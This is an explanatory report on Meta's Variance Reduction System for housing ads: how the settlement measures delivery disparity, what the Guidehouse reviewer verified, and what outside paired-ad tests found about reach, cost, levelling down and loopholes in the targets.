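variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and the delivered audience is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. One impression in ten would have to move from women to men for the delivered shares to match the eligible shares. Meta calculates variance separately for sex and for estimated race, which it groups as White, African American, Hispanic and Other.

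The eligible audience consists of people who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People count in proportion to the number of ads they saw. If equal numbers of men and women are eligible but women saw 60% of the ads, women's eligible share is 60%. This weighting makes practical sense because heavy users give Meta more chances to show them an ad, but it also ties the goal to Meta's past delivery. Ebadolahi (2025) argues that the goal should not depend on earlier delivery in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn based on the Imana study.

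The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads with a variance of at most 10%, and for the share with at most 5%. A variance of 10% still allows sizeable differences. In the example above, men received 0.8 times their eligible share and women 1.2 times theirs, a ratio of 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule. Small groups can fare much worse, because the variance can still be 10% when Black users make up 15% of the eligible audience but receive 5% of the impressions.

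VRS also leaves out most of the attributes in the government's complaint, which covered religion, disability, familial status and national origin as well as race, color and sex. It does not check groups defined by more than one attribute, such as Black women.

### The reviewer's findings

Meta and the Justice Department chose the consulting firm Guidehouse to check compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers housing ads that finished running between May and August 2024. The table shows the percentage of ads within each variance limit.

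| Measure | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, which rose in stages during 2023. The first target for estimated race was for 72.2% of ads with over 1,000 impressions to be within 10%.

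Guidehouse recalculated these results from a table that Meta supplied, with one row per ad and total impressions for each group. It could not see data on individual users. To check the earlier steps, it created synthetic data for 10 million users and 10,000 ads, and compared Meta's processing of the data with its own. The results agreed closely, which is good evidence that Meta did the calculations correctly, but much weaker evidence that the real counts were right. As Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information on costs.

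Some impressions were missing from the calculations, for example because Meta didn't know a user's sex or area. Guidehouse tested the worst case by counting as failures all ads with a large discrepancy in their counts or too small a sample of eligible users. The result closest to its target was for estimated race within 10%, among ads with at least 300 impressions. It fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

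### Estimated race and privacy noise

Meta assigns people to a racial group if BISG gives them at least a 50% probability of belonging to it. Guidehouse also tried a 60% cut-off on its synthetic data. Without privacy noise, this raised the share of ads within 10% from 78.3% to 80.8% among ads with over 1,000 impressions, but lowered the share within 5% from 53.5% to 52.2% among ads with at least 300. Changes of this size would not have made Meta miss any target on the real ads, because it beat every target by a wider margin.

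However, this test compared one set of estimates with another, not with people's actual race. If BISG misclassifies many Black users as white, as a related method did with North Carolina voters, both cut-offs can miss the same disparity. Imana and colleagues warn that auditors who ignore such errors may underestimate disparities in ad delivery.

The noise comes from differential privacy, which adds random amounts to totals so that nobody can use them to work out facts about one person. The noise can greatly change the result for a single ad. When Meta processed the same synthetic data 30 times, one ad's variance ranged from 3.1% to 14.1%. On average, the noise changed the share of ads within either limit by less than 0.6 percentage points.

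Noise usually makes the results look slightly worse, because an ad that matches its eligible shares exactly has a variance of zero, and noise can only increase it. Guidehouse identified two exceptions. Noise can make the results look better if many ads are just above a limit, but in this period more were just below. It can also do so when a group has very few impressions, because Meta replaces negative counts with zero, which Guidehouse accepted as standard practice.

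The two sources disagree about how much the reviewer knows. Imana and colleagues say that Meta did not tell the reviewer how strong the privacy guarantee was, while Guidehouse says that the noise settings are in the January 2023 agreement in which Meta and the Justice Department set the targets.

### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running the same ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and once undeclared. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six other ads: two for universities and one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and financial products. They chose ads that seemed likely to reach one group more than another.

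Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The researchers built each audience from the public records of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't report viewers' race to advertisers, so the researchers took Black voters from some media markets and white voters from others, and inferred race from where the ad appeared. Six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and sex gave 36 pairs.

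VRS reduced the racial differences. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, and 15 of those were below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS, so there was less to correct.

The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that used VRS. This method favours VRS, because those ads will tend to be close to their own average. But a separate check supports the finding. Meta had matched more of the white voters than of the Black voters to accounts, so about 43% of the matched audience was Black, close to the researchers' estimate of 42%.

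With VRS, however, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. Higher bids for people whom an ad would otherwise miss use up a fixed budget sooner. These averages come from small, one-day campaigns for products other than housing, so the effects for a large housing advertiser could be quite different. To keep the two ads in each pair from competing with each other, they were also shown to different people, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers.

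### Equality with less access for everyone

A system can make groups equal by levelling down, which means reducing what the better-off group receives without helping the other. If an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, cutting its reach to 350 of each would remove the gap but leave both groups with less access.

Imana and colleagues looked for this effect in the six pairs that used the hair-product ad. In four, the ad reached fewer people in both groups when VRS was on. In another, one group lost many viewers without a corresponding gain in the other. Six pairs with one ad cannot show how often levelling down happens to housing ads, but the settlement's targets do not prevent it. The researchers recommend requiring that total impressions do not fall, much as a release rule can limit increases in any group's error rate.

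Counting impressions instead of people creates another loophole. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each account for half the impressions. If the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the variance is zero, even though the ad reached 100 times as many men as women.

The targets also give every ad above the minimum size the same weight. About a fifth of ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, and Meta could in theory let those be the largest ads. To see how much this might matter, the researchers used a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes data on their size. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions.

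This risk is hypothetical, and Guidehouse's figures are somewhat reassuring, because ads with over 1,000 impressions did better than the wider group that included smaller ones. But an ad with a million impressions is in the same category as one with 1,001, so the figures don't show how the largest ads performed. The reviewer could check this by comparing the sizes of the ads that meet the limits with the sizes of those that don't.

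In public updates defending VRS during 2023, Austin, a Meta vice president, cited reports by the reviewer, Guidehouse, as verification that the system met the agreed standards. He also wrote that approaches to fairness in advertising were still evolving, but that Meta could not wait for consensus. The critics' own tests also found that VRS reduces variance, but they object to its costs and to the choice of targets. Guidehouse's task was only to verify compliance with those targets.

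### Splitting the budget

To test whether the extra cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler correction. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They then compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign that used VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group and cost less per person.

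One possible reason is that Meta's software could still select the people who were cheapest to reach within each group, without correcting the balance between groups. Splitting the budget is also easier to explain to an advertiser than a hidden change to each bid. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, because one group may cost more to reach. The published results compare reach and cost but not variance, so they do not show that splitting the budget would meet the settlement's targets.

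Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they target, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers options based on protected attributes. Meta would therefore have to split the budgets itself, using estimated race. Allocating money by race could also lead to a claim of disparate treatment. Each added attribute multiplies the number of campaigns. Two sexes and four racial categories require eight, and adding three age bands would make 24. The researchers present the method as evidence that a cheaper correction is possible, not as a finished replacement.

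### When the targets are voluntary or expire

The researchers also ran the hair-product ad as an employment ad and as a credit ad, on three audiences each.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| None of these | 60–65% |

The variance for the employment and credit versions of the ad stayed above 10%, close to the level without VRS. Meta had extended the system to these ads voluntarily, with no binding targets. This evidence comes from only one ad, but it suggests that a company can run the same system much less strictly when nobody enforces a limit.

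Housing ads may now be in the same position. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, along with Meta's duty to meet the targets and report every four months. The Justice Department's case page, which dates from January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. Later reports may exist elsewhere, but the page doesn't show whether Meta met the targets after August 2024 or kept VRS running after the oversight ended.

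In late June 2026, Meta's instructions for developers still listed limits on targeting housing ads by age and sex. Those limits restrict advertisers' choices but do not correct how the ads are delivered. Because VRS left the underlying models in place, switching it off would let any skew they still produce return to ad delivery at once.

Outsiders can still test for that with the paired method, which needs only an ordinary advertiser's account and a suitable audience list. At the study's budgets, each pair costs $40. Repeating the test with the same ads would show whether declaring an ad as housing still changes who sees it.
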